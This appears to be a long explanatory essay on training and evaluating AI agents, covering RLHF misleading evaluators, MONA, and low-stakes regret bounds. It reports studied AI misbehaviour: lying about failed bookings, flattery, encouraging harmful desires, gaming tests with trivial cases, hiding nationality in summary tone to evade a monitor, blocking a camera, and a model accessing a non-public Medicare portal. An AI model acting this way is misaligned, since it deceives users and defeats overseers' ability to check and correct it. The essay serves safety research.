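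Lying can also raise an AI's rating when the simulator is accurate. If a hesitant customer will buy the best television only after hearing an exaggerated account of it, the exaggeration leads to a good result, and a rating based only on the result rewards it. An evaluator who objects to being lied to would have to check the advice against the facts and deduct points for the lie.

The more serious difficulty is building a good enough simulator. A product table shows whether a television meets a requirement, but a simulator for the network agent would have to predict what unknown attackers will do. If it never simulates the intruder who stays hidden, the team's hindsight will be as misleading as its foresight. Liang and colleagues expect that long, many-stage processes will need more elaborate simulation.

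### Experiments with human evaluators

An earlier experiment seemed to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead real people about work that is already finished. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, people had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, earned more for correct judgements.

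The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two simplest tests, which was roughly how people checked programs. Approval rose in every case, while correctness barely improved. The table also gives the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct.

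| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | False positives before training | False positives after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained on judgements of arguments, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers in the reading task, which is worse than chance and up from an already high 42.9%. The trained reading models fabricated more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators thought of. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training, but still made more mistakes.

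Later work has cast doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They fixed the bugs for one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. According to a reader's comment on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen defends the setup as realistic.

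We should therefore not cite those percentages as the effect of standard RLHF. The human judgements may be evidence that a model trained hard against a flawed score can easily fool people who are short of time, but they do not show how often normal training produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues still consider it clearly true in theory that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they write that this has also happened in practice.

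### Training on ratings from users

Ratings from a chatbot's users are cheaper than ratings from paid evaluators, but they are probably easier to manipulate. A model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its response, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most evaluators share. In a conversation with a user, however, it can learn what that person wants to hear.

Carroll, one of the three critics, had studied this with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models in four kinds of conversation.

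In one, users described a harmful desire, such as a temptation to take drugs, and liked responses that encouraged it. In another, they asked for advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the third, which was about politics, the chatbot learned to agree with whatever the user believed. In the fourth, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. The chatbot started as a safety-trained model that behaved well in almost all cases, except for some of its advice on trying harmful things. It developed the behaviours described above within a few rounds.

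Few real users would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first kind of conversation but made only 2% of the users open to such manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their harmful desires, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This makes the problem hard to find. Someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

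The remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot steered users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to detect.

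No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The results show that such training can teach a chatbot to find and exploit a small group of users, if users like these exist and the chatbot can recognise them. The study didn't measure how many real users would reward harmful advice.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

A real case followed within six months, when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

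According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment, and the changes were made at the same time, so we can't tell how much the user ratings contributed.

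The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial could hardly have caught the flattery, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the responses at the time. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

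*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports a similar conclusion about user ratings from a team improving chatbots in production. A model that predicted thumbs-up ratings agreed well with the team's usual reward model when they compared versions of the chatbot, but it was unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often left clarifying questions unrated but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the predictor came to favour flattery.

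The team now uses these predictions only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses. This reduces the optimization pressure to exploit the predictor's errors, but the top-ranked response still tends to be somewhat overrated (the winner's curse).

### How far AI systems can move people

These failures did not require an unusually persuasive AI, since a false claim about a television is enough if the customer can't check it. But current systems are also more persuasive than people who argue for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured this in almost 19,000 text conversations. In most of these, a participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

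Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. Ordinary online workers raised it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI system that had beaten them, they reached 9.7. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

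Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to the amount of information the AI systems gave. The systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, in replies of nearly 300 words that arrived almost instantly. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were very poor at noticing them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. An evaluator with the same weakness would give an AI higher scores for adding claims, whether or not they were true.

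When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring for politics but doesn't help much with training, because developers usually collect ratings straight after the conversation, when the effect is largest.

The comparison with evaluators is imperfect. The participants were judging political proposals, most of which have no correct answer, and nobody paid them for accuracy. The AI systems were instructed to persuade. A security team that is looking for mistakes should be harder to sway, though none of these experiments measured how much harder.

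Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies may partly help. When the researchers limited an AI system to replies of about 50 words, at the speed of a human writer, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A company could limit its agent's descriptions in the same way, or have a second AI argue against each proposal. But a 50-word limit would also cut details the team needs to judge a complicated change, and the limited system still moved people by nearly 10 points.

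## Approving in advance or waiting for results

A security team can reward its network agent based on how things look a month after a change, or immediately if the team expects the change to work.

Rewarding an agent for results requires a measurement that the agent can't corrupt and results that arrive soon enough to use in training. Chess meets both conditions. Network security meets neither very well, because an agent that controls the logging also controls how many alarms the team sees, and some break-ins take years to come to light. If the team instead rewards changes it approves in advance, it doesn't have to wait, and the agent gains nothing by corrupting the measurement of results, since its reward doesn't depend on it. But the team has to foresee which changes will help, and it will reject some good ones because it can't see why they would work.

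RLHF already rewards a single chatbot reply based on approval given before its results are known, and a chatbot can exploit this, for example by making a false claim about a television. In tasks with many steps, an early step can also change what the evaluator sees at the end.

### Judging the steps or the final answer

Researchers who train models to solve mathematics problems distinguish *outcome supervision*, which rewards the final answer, from *process supervision*, which judges each step of the working. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two on school word problems. Outcome supervision produced about as many correct answers as process supervision and needed less labelling, but more of its correct answers came from faulty reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used harder competition problems.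 A reward model trained on people's judgements of each step was better at picking a correct solution out of many candidates than one trained on final answers.

In both studies, the model could not influence how the researchers checked the final answer. When a model can, process supervision may not be enough. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually add the rewards for the steps to the reward for the result. An agent trained on the total learns to take steps that look good and also lead to a high final score, by whatever means. If corrupting the final measurement raises that score enough, the agent can earn a higher total even when the step that makes the corruption possible is rated slightly lower.

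### Training each step separately

The title stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method from Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the successive steps of a task with T steps, it adjusts step i to increase

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + … + γ^(T−i)·r_T,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA adjusts step i to increase only

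rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the evaluator's approval, an estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, because it ignores later rewards. The evaluator does look ahead, so the agent can still learn to prepare for the future in ways that make sense to the evaluator.

In practice, training works as follows.

1. The agent takes a step, such as writing tests for a program.
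2. The evaluator scores the immediate result and estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The agent continues from the new situation, and the evaluator scores the next step in the same way.
4. The developer cuts the record of the task into single steps and trains the agent on each as if it were a complete task.

Suppose the agent sets up an exploit in the first step and collects a large reward from it in the third. MONA reinforces the third step but not the first, so the agent has no incentive to set up the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues use the term *multi-step reward hacking* for exploits like this, in which at least two steps are necessary for the high reward.

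Farquhar and colleagues also state this as a theorem about incentives. When a MONA agent chooses a step, it can gain by influencing the immediate reward, the approval and the situation right after that step, but not any later situation or reward. An ordinarily trained agent can gain by influencing later situations and rewards as well.

MONA therefore doesn't stop an agent from misleading the evaluator within a single step, because the agent still gets more reward if a persuasive message raises its approval. Farquhar and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, which they expect to work better on one step than on a long series of steps. The theorem also covers only what training rewards, so a model that wants to exploit its evaluator for some other reason may still do so.

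### A worked example with two steps

Suppose the network agent has to deal with suspicious traffic to an old server. In the first step, it either keeps detailed logging on that server or switches it off. Switching it off saves storage worth 1 point. In the second step, it either repairs the server, which takes it offline for a few hours, or leaves it alone. The team scores the result by the alarms over the next month, with a penalty for any time offline.

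With logging on, repairing the server scores 6 and leaving it alone scores 2. With logging off, there are no alarms whatever the agent does, so repairing scores 8 and leaving it alone scores 10. The plan with the highest measured score is therefore to switch off logging and leave the server open to intruders, which the team would reject if it understood the plan.

The team doesn't realise that the agent could exploit the logging. It only has a general feeling that logs are useful, so its approval is 5 for keeping them and 2 for switching them off. The table shows what each training method compares at the first step, with γ = 1.

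| First step | Storage saved | Approval | Best score at the second step | Total for ordinary training | Total for MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logging on | 0 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Switch logging off | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

An agent trained the ordinary way switches off the logging, even though its reward includes the same approval. The team's preference for logs is worth 3 points, but switching them off gains 1 point in storage and 4 points at the second step. MONA leaves out the 4 points, so the agent keeps the logging on. At the second step, the agent repairs the server because that earns 6 points and the alternative earns 2.

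To prevent the exploit under ordinary training, the team would have to rate keeping the logs more than 5 points above switching them off. Under MONA, a difference of just over 1 point is enough. If the exploit were worth 100 points instead of 10, the team would need a difference of more than 95 points under ordinary training, but still only just over 1 under MONA. So a mild and rather vague preference can protect the team from an exploit it has never thought of.

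Now suppose the team wrongly comes to believe that most alarms from this server are false and distract it from real attacks. It raises its approval for switching off the logging from 2 to 6. The agent trained with MONA now compares 5 for keeping the logging on with 7 for switching it off, and switches it off. At the second step, it compares 8 for repairing the server with 10 for leaving it alone, and doesn't repair it. The team's one wrong belief about the first step is enough for the agent to carry out the whole plan that the team would have rejected, although MONA trained each step separately and never rewarded the first step for what happened at the second.

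### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings where they expected ordinary training to find an exploit. In each setting, MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and approval, so the comparison isolates the effect of letting later rewards influence earlier steps.

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The program earned points for passing the tests. The model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement in training.

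After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training was cheating. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. Later in training it settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. The MONA model sorted the list. Across ten training runs for each method, MONA earned a lower measured reward but did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

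The second setting was about hiding information. A model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

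The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4, and the model with ordinary training scored higher. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but wrote that an English teacher with identical figures had "very little disposable income". The monitor almost never objected to either model.

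An accident suggests that the model did not learn this code to get past the monitor. In one run, the researchers mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the original model already avoided mentioning nationality, so it found the indirect method first. A developer could therefore get hidden reasoning of this kind without penalising open reasoning.

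The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The agent is supposed to push in one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in two. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that plays as intended. Agents trained with MONA learned to push in one box, while agents that took more future steps into account learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, MONA agents solved the task less reliably. Having them look a few steps further ahead restored good performance without the cheating, but looking too far ahead brought the cheating back. An agent that started out blocking the camera every time stopped doing so when trained with MONA, which shows that the method can remove an exploit as well as keep an agent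 from discovering one.

The researchers also built a fourth setting, a series of auctions in which they expected two agents to learn to collude under ordinary training. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the results were much the same under both methods. The researchers call this test inconclusive. The three successes come from settings designed to contain an exploit, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents would find one through ordinary training in real work.

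### How much of the success is due to MONA

The programming experiment raises a question about why MONA worked. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test can be correct. If the rater judged only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would score the same at the first step, so MONA would give the model no incentive to write thorough ones, and the model would keep whatever tendency it already had.

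Lindner agreed that there would be no pressure either way in that case, though he expected the model's initial habits to favour reasonable tests. He thought the rater probably also had a slight bias towards thorough tests, even though it was instructed to judge only correctness. He considered this realistic, because a person would also find ten copies of the same test strange. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. They also penalised the program for length, which discouraged the model from listing the right answer to every test.

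The experiment is still good evidence that later rewards caused the cheating, since the same rater scored both models. It is weaker evidence that MONA would be enough without a rater that slightly prefers good work. In the server example, a team without that preference would give both first steps the same approval. The agent would then switch off the logging to gain the 1 point for storage.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined where the approval comes from. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that the DeepMind researchers had released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the original runs, so this was a check of the published data, not an independent replication.

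Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One simple model predicted how likely a move was to lead to the intended result, another predicted how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it played as intended in only 11.9% of games. An agent that rarely pushes in one box has little chance to push in two, so the absence of cheating is very weak evidence that the learned approval prevents it. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each version once. The low success rate could also disappear with more training.

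### How results get back into the approval

The cheating came back in the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how the step turned out. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The model in training learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. It no longer needed to coordinate with its own later step, because it could exploit how the copy reacted.

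They describe a range of ways to produce the approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the evaluator produces the approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts how well they could finish the task themselves after this step | The agent gets no credit for steps that only a more skilled agent could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The evaluator may misjudge the step |
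| Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that an exploit will cause it |
| Finishes the task themselves and uses the score | The agent can nudge the evaluator into completing an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can set up any exploit that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality | The incentives are those of ordinary training |

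The experiments mainly used approval of the second type. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be the right choice, and they recommend it over hindsight feedback such as RLHS. The two methods address different failures. Hindsight feedback worked well in the online shop because the chatbot couldn't change the product table that determined the results. It is much riskier when the agent can influence how the results will look, as it can on the network.

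Christiano warns about approving actions because similar ones seemed to work. This warning also applies to approval in advance, because an evaluator who never looks at the results of the current step can still rely on the results of earlier ones.

The server example shows how this can completely undo MONA. Suppose that in the team's records of earlier cases, the second step usually ended with a score of 6 when logging stayed on and 10 when it was off. If the team uses these figures as its approval, MONA compares 0 + 6 = 6 with 1 + 10 = 11. Ordinary training without approval would compare the same totals. The team has approved the step in advance, but its forecast includes the scores that the exploit produces.

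Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result with the same implication. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that earns the highest total reward. They present this as proof that MONA can perform as well as ordinary training when the approval is good enough. The result also implies that if the highest reward comes from an exploit, MONA finds the exploit.

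Choosing the records carefully helps only partly. The team could exclude every case that involved an AI agent, to rule out figures that were corrupted on purpose. But a company that switched off logging to save money would also have seen fewer alarms. To learn anything from that case, the team would need evidence that doesn't depend on the alarms, such as a later investigation of the server by outside experts.

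Filan, citing the researcher Richard Ngo, raised a related objection in the interview, which applies to approval that uses no records. An evaluator who judges a step by imagining what follows can misjudge the imagined future as well as the real one. In Ngo's example, an AI writes the opening paragraph of a book. The evaluator imagines the finished book selling well, fails to notice that it will be propaganda for AI, and approves. The AI then has a reason to pursue a long plan even though training rewards it one paragraph at a time.

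This objection is correct, and the theorem about incentives allows for it, since the agent can gain by influencing its approval. Lindner's argument earlier in the interview weakens the objection somewhat. Under MONA, preparation for an exploit earns a reward only if it looks at least as good to the evaluator as honest work does. He expects most such preparation to look odd, even to someone who couldn't say what was wrong with it. This is plausible for ten copies of the same test, but less so for a paragraph by a very capable writer, which could look excellent and still lead to a result the reader would not want.

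### What approval gives up

An agent trained on approval has no incentive to use a good strategy that the evaluator cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in their second game looked like a mistake to leading players, who understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. An evaluator who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. AlphaGo could learn such moves from the results of games because the rules of Go determine who has won, and no move can corrupt the result.

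An agent trained this way can still do better than the evaluator could alone. Suppose the approval for each step equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect if they took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues show that a perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much reward as the expert, because at every step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over, and the expert's own choice is always one of the options. The agent can do better than the expert wherever it finds a step that the expert would not have thought of but can see the value of. It is therefore limited by what the evaluator can recognise as useful. But the proof assumes that the approval is accurate, and it measures success by the reward, not by true value.

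Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still find most exploits by monitoring more closely and then correct the reward. They expect this to become harder as agents improve. In their example, an agent trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a basic scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer then includes the scanner's reports in the reward during ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because the evaluator would see compressing the code as no more useful than leaving it alone.

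A developer that adopts MONA has to accept a lower measured score to avoid exploits it may never have seen. This is hard to justify inside a company, because a developer that can see the exploits may prefer to correct the reward, and to one that can't, ordinary training will appear to work better. The case for MONA is therefore strongest where even a rare hidden failure would be unacceptable and the agent can influence the measurement.

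The developer must also decide how much counts as one step. If a step is a single command, the evaluator can examine it closely but may struggle to judge what it contributes to a project that takes thousands of commands. If a step is a week of work, the agent can set up an exploit and benefit from it within the same step, and MONA does not protect against that. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size at which an agent could do unacceptable harm, so a highly capable agent could need very short steps.

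The developer can still make some use of results. The security team could train its agent on approval alone, then investigate a year later whether the network had become safer and use the findings to decide whether to keep the agent. Choosing between a few versions of an agent this way also favours versions whose results look better than they are. But it involves far less searching than training does, so it is much less likely to turn up an elaborate exploit.

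## High stakes and late correction

An evaluator who misjudges an action may discover the mistake later, but how much that helps depends on how much damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it. In 2021, Paul Christiano defined a *low-stakes setting* as one in which no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

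An AI that answers routine customer emails nearly fits this setting, because one poor reply does little harm and the company can retrain the AI within a week. The network agent fits less well, since a single change could delete the company's backups. The setting also requires that if AI systems start trying to corrupt their own training or seize control of resources, the developer has time to retrain them before anything irreversible happens.

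### Why average accuracy is enough

A score whose errors average to zero can still ruin the training, because training makes overrated actions more common. In a low-stakes setting, this damage is temporary. Suppose the email AI learns that promising a refund earns a high score, even when the company doesn't owe one. If it writes 1,000 replies a week, 5% of them contain such a promise, and each promise loses the company 10 points, the total loss is 500 points a week. The team then finds the promises in a sample of that week's replies, corrects the scores and retrains the AI.

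The scores have to be accurate on average for the replies the AI writes now, so the team must keep checking new samples as training changes the replies. But the team doesn't have to anticipate every unusual request before the AI goes into use. When customers start asking about something new, the AI may answer badly for a while, and retraining on those answers will correct it.

### A bound on the total loss

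Christiano states the goal mathematically. Let U_t(a) be the expected value of everything that follows if the AI takes action a at step t and behaves well at every later step. Let ρ be the most that the choice of action at any one step can change this value, k the number of decisions the AI makes before the developer can retrain it on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the AI's total loss, compared with an AI that behaves well throughout, should be at most about

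ρk√T.

Researchers who study learning from a stream of decisions call this loss *regret*. It cannot exceed ρT, the loss if every decision were as bad as possible. The table shows the bound for ρ = 1 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Decisions before retraining (k) | Bound on the total loss | As a share of ρT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% |
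| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000% |

With k = 10,000 the bound is empty, because it allows ten times the worst possible loss.

The argument for the bound starts by splitting the total loss into the losses from single decisions. Suppose good behaviour throughout would be worth 100 points. The AI's first decision lowers the best result still achievable to 98, the second leaves it at 98, and the third lowers it to 93. The losses are 2, 0 and 5, and they add up to the whole shortfall of 7. In general,

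total loss = Σ [U_t(a*_t) − U_t(a_t)],

where a_t is the action the AI took and a*_t is what a well-behaved AI would have done in its place.

The next step is to show that learning keeps this sum small. After each decision, the training algorithm adjusts the AI's parameters by an amount proportional to a step size η. Small steps make the AI slow to correct its mistakes, while large steps make it overreact to single cases. In the standard theory, ignoring constants, slow correction adds about 1/η to the sum and overreaction adds about ηT. The total is smallest when η = 1/√T, which makes each term √T. Multiplying by ρ gives the bound for an AI that the developer retrains after every decision. Christiano expects basically the same argument to work when retraining takes longer.

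Since the bound grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the AI is in use, but this can take a very long time. The network agent proposes 4,000 changes a day, so if the company carried them all out and retrained the agent weekly, k would be 28,000. The bound would then remain empty for the first 784 million decisions, or over 500 years. The bound describes the worst case, so the actual loss could be far smaller, but the company could not use the bound to rule out a large loss.

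### What the argument leaves open

The standard theory applies to *convex* problems, in which the training error is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and nobody can usually prove much about how well the network will learn. Christiano replies that the comparison should be with the best model that training can find. If training finds only mediocre models, this hurts well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems alike. Any satisfactory method of alignment also has to explain why a well-behaved model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one, and he thinks this is basically what the bound needs. He found the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with the theory, but his argument is heuristic and not a proof.

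The other gap, which matters more for evaluation, is that the argument assumes the developer can calculate U_t(a), or at least estimate it without systematic error. In practice, the best action may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore settles for a weaker goal, that the AI should do as well in expectation as a well-behaved one, given what we can know.

He accepts this gap because he uses the low-stakes setting to isolate one part of the alignment problem. If no single decision can be disastrous, the main remaining difficulty is finding a good enough score. We can add a bad score to the bound. If the score misjudges the difference between the best action and the chosen one by b points on average, the total loss can be as high as

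ρk√T + bT.

The second term grows as fast as the number of decisions, and faster retraining does nothing to reduce it.

### Many small changes that nobody understands

A series of low-stakes decisions can still lead to a bad result. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No AI could take over suddenly, but the situation could still get steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps.

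Small harms could also add up on the company's network. Suppose one in every 100 of the agent's changes raises the yearly chance of a serious break-in by 0.001 percentage points. If a break-in counts as a loss of 1,000 points, each of these harmful changes adds an expected loss of a hundredth of a point a year, which no reviewer would notice. But the agent makes 40 harmful changes a day, or 14,600 a year. If nobody reverses any of them, after a year the yearly chance of a break-in will be 14.6 percentage points higher, an expected loss of 146 points a year.

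Retraining the agent every night does not prevent this. Each harmful change also makes somebody's work slightly easier, so it gets a good score, and retraining on those scores makes such changes more common. Retraining corrects an error only after someone has noticed it and changed the scores, so the delay before correction is as long as the error stays hidden, however often the team retrains.

People may also become worse at noticing problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the skills needed to supervise it. It draws on what Bainbridge (1983) called the irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails. People who supervise AI agents repeatedly approve requests and eventually stop reading them closely. The paper also warns that training AI on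 feedback from these people could reinforce the problem. It is a position paper that draws on research about many kinds of automation, so it doesn't show how quickly a team like the one in the example would lose its skill. But if it is right, the delay before correction could grow while the agent's work gets worse.

The team would be more likely to notice the added risk if it compared the network with last year's configuration rather than only with last week's, because the weekly increases are almost undetectable on their own but add up over a year.

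It seems premature to conclude, as one reader of Christiano's proposal later did, that the low-stakes problem looks fairly easy and that existing techniques have mostly solved it. Evaluators still miss failures that a log doesn't show and believe false claims that they can't check. Both problems remain even when each mistake does little harm.

### Twelve weeks from action to notice

A case from 2026 shows how long correction can take even when a single action is serious enough to report. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. While researching Australian government spending on medicines for one of its tasks, the model entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

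EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. Four weeks after that, on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September.

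OpenAI found the incident while reviewing its earlier training and testing, a review it began after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without the July attack, the delay might have been much longer. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

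OpenAI could not correct its training in response to this incident until August, and Services Australia could not act on OpenAI's findings until September. In the bound, k counts only decisions made before retraining, so it leaves out the time others need to protect themselves.

OpenAI's account of the consequences also changed after it notified the agency. The email of 10 September said the review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The later public statement, quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. In both accounts, OpenAI found no access to individual patients' records. The portal doesn't hold such records, so its contents limited the harm more than anyone's supervision of the model did.

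The case also weakens the assumption that mistakes during training are harmless. The model was not in public use, but it was acting on real computers that belonged to other people. A developer who considers the stakes only from the day of release would overlook those actions.

OpenAI has since tried to shorten the delays. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney in October, it promised to notify affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. It has also added real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training makes unauthorised contact with the internet, and it reported a later case to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. An alarm like this can detect a sudden intrusion quickly, but it would not help with 14,600 authorised changes that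 each do a little harm.

### One act that nobody can undo

The low-stakes setting excludes irreversible disasters by definition. If the network agent can destroy the company's records and backups with one command, then ρ is roughly the value of the whole company, and the bound is useless even with k = 1. The team might learn exactly what went wrong and improve the agent, but too late to save the company.

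Ordinary learning is poorly suited to such cases. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out, most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially rely on trying every kind of behaviour. They study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, but only a limited number of times. Each decision has some probability μ_t of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product

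μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T,

the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

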